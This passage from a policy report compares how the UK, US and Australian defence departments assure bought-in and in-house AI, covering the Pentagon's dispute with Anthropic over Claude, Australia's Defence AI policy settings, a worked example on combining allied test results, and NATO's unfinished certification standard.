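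The designation is poor evidence about how well Claude works, and buyers elsewhere should not treat it as a failed test. The legal question was whether relying on Claude exposed the department to a security risk, so the court did not have to decide whether Claude summarises reports accurately or plans supply runs safely. The Pentagon's worry still matters for assurance because a system that its supplier can switch off is less dependable, whatever its error rate. A technical inspection of the installation could have largely settled the two sides' disagreement about whether Anthropic could interrupt the service.

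The "any lawful use" term creates a separate problem. A supplier's limit can mean that nobody has tested the product for the forbidden use, as with the suspension clauses in the Raven Assist example. If the supplier deletes the limit, the contract permits the use, but there is no new evidence to support it. The Pentagon would still have to test the model for that use, as it would with its own model.

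Replacing a model also makes earlier test results obsolete. A contractor that had tested its planning tool with Claude would have to test it again with another company's model. In May the Pentagon agreed with eight other companies to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to Vincent. It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon held their models to the standards it had applied to Claude.

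NSPM-11 has since made part of this approach general policy. It requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, for example for testing or mission-critical work, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. This waiver process is clearer than the one for testing requirements, but it belongs to a rule about the company's conduct rather than the quality of its product.

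### Australia's single policy

Australia applies the same policy to bought-in and in-house AI. The Australian Department of Defence's eleven-page *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025), released in March 2026, covers AI for use by Defence at every stage from research to decommissioning, in office functions as well as warfighting. It expressly includes frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, has its own framework.

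The settings require Defence to use AI lawfully, follow five principles, and apply controls in proportion to the risk. An identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, must answer for each system. When a system moves from acquisition into service, for example, the officer responsible for buying it must document its risks, limitations and controls, and explain them to the next officer. If the traffic company's detector had never been tried in snow, the first officer should record that and tell the next one.

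However, an officer can pass on only what the supplier has disclosed. The settings impose no duties on suppliers, so an Australian buyer has to obtain provenance records, a list of known errors and access to the model through the contract, perhaps with the Digital Transformation Agency's optional clauses. An officer who forgot to ask for these could complete the handover properly and still leave out the most important facts.

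Australia's principle that the relationship between an AI system's inputs and outputs must be "traceable" may be harder to meet than its drafters intended. Nobody can fully trace how a neural network labels a picture, regardless of who trained the network. JSP 936 allows other evidence instead. Australian officials probably want good logs and a reasonable explanation, but a supplier cannot be sure of that from the text.

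The settings lack detail about testing. They mention test and evaluation once, as an example of a control measure, and require it to be "robust". They do not specify who should test, whether the testers should be independent, or how the tests should cover the conditions of use. Like the settings, JSP 936 has no scale of dependability, but it requires tests across the operating domain, separate data for checking, and retesting after updates. Two Australian officers could follow the settings in good faith and ask the traffic company for very different amounts of proof.

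The document sets policy but does not specify methods for carrying it out. The department's Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre is supposed to develop ways of monitoring and assuring compliance, and detailed instructions may already exist inside the department. The document does not describe a process for waiving its requirements, which might mean that no one can waive them or that officials will decide case by case.

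| Question | United Kingdom | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the rules depend on origin? | No: both need the same confidence | General assurance rules cover all AI, but some duties fall only on suppliers | No: one policy covers all AI for Defence's use |
| What must suppliers provide? | Evidence of competence, plus what the contract requires for JSP 936 | Documents on truthfulness and neutrality for language models; other evidence by contract | Nothing specified in the policy |
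| Who tests? | MOD teams, suppliers and outside testers | Mostly the services, with a smaller central office overseeing major programmes | Not specified |
| Who may waive? | Teams may tailor requirements after assessing the risk | A monthly board, for requirements outside statute | No process described |

Australia is most specific about weapons. It is a party to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, so it must review new weapons under Article 36. Its staff must also seek legal advice as early as possible when they study, develop, acquire or adopt AI for a weapon. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policy.

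### Relying on an ally's checks

These differences matter to the MOD because it buys so much American technology. Under paragraph 113 of JSP 936, the RAISO has to be satisfied that AI developed outside the UK meets British ethical policy. An American approval is not enough by itself, because the officials who gave it were applying American policy. But ignoring American evidence would be wasteful, especially if the US Army had already flown the same detector for months.

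The MOD should therefore ask for the test results behind an approval, and ask which version the Americans tested, in what conditions, and whether anyone waived a requirement. The last question has become more important since January 2026. A detector "approved for use" might have passed every test in the manual, or the Barrier Removal Board might have waived half of them. With a 30-day update cycle, British officials could also receive careful evidence about a model the Americans have already replaced.

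Even good test results can be misleading when two countries combine them. Suppose American testers record 2,000 encounters with protected vehicles in a desert without an error, and the British add 995 in woodland, also without an error. On paper, those 2,995 clean trials are enough to show a failure rate below the British limit of 1 in 1,000. But if the detector's true failure rate were 1 in 10,000 in the desert and 1 in 500 in woodland, twice the limit, it would still have about an 11 percent chance of passing the combined test. If all 2,995 trials were in woodland, that chance would be about a quarter of 1 percent. The desert results are useful to an army that expects to fight in a desert, but they cannot replace woodland tests.

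The British could save more work by reusing American findings that do not depend on where British forces fight. American reviewers might have examined the traffic company's provenance records under a non-disclosure agreement, attacked the model with access to its weights, or checked its list of components. If the company and the US Army agreed to share those findings, the MOD would have far less to repeat. Secrecy could prevent sharing, especially of findings about how to fool the detector.

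A common standard would make such exchanges easier. In February 2023 NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, made up of representatives from member states, began work on a certification standard for responsible AI, which it hoped to finish by the end of that year. The standard was meant to turn NATO's principles for responsible use into practical checks that companies and military bodies could apply to new projects. In its revised AI strategy of July 2024, NATO still described a need for an alliance-wide system of testing and evaluation. As of December 2026 NATO does not appear to have published a finished standard, so a British buyer cannot ask the traffic company for a NATO certificate.

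If the standard does appear, its value to the MOD will depend on whether certificates come with the supporting evidence. British officials could judge how much work they still had to do if a certificate gave the version, the test conditions and the number of failures. If it recorded only a pass, the RAISO would have the same questions about a Norwegian product as about an American one.
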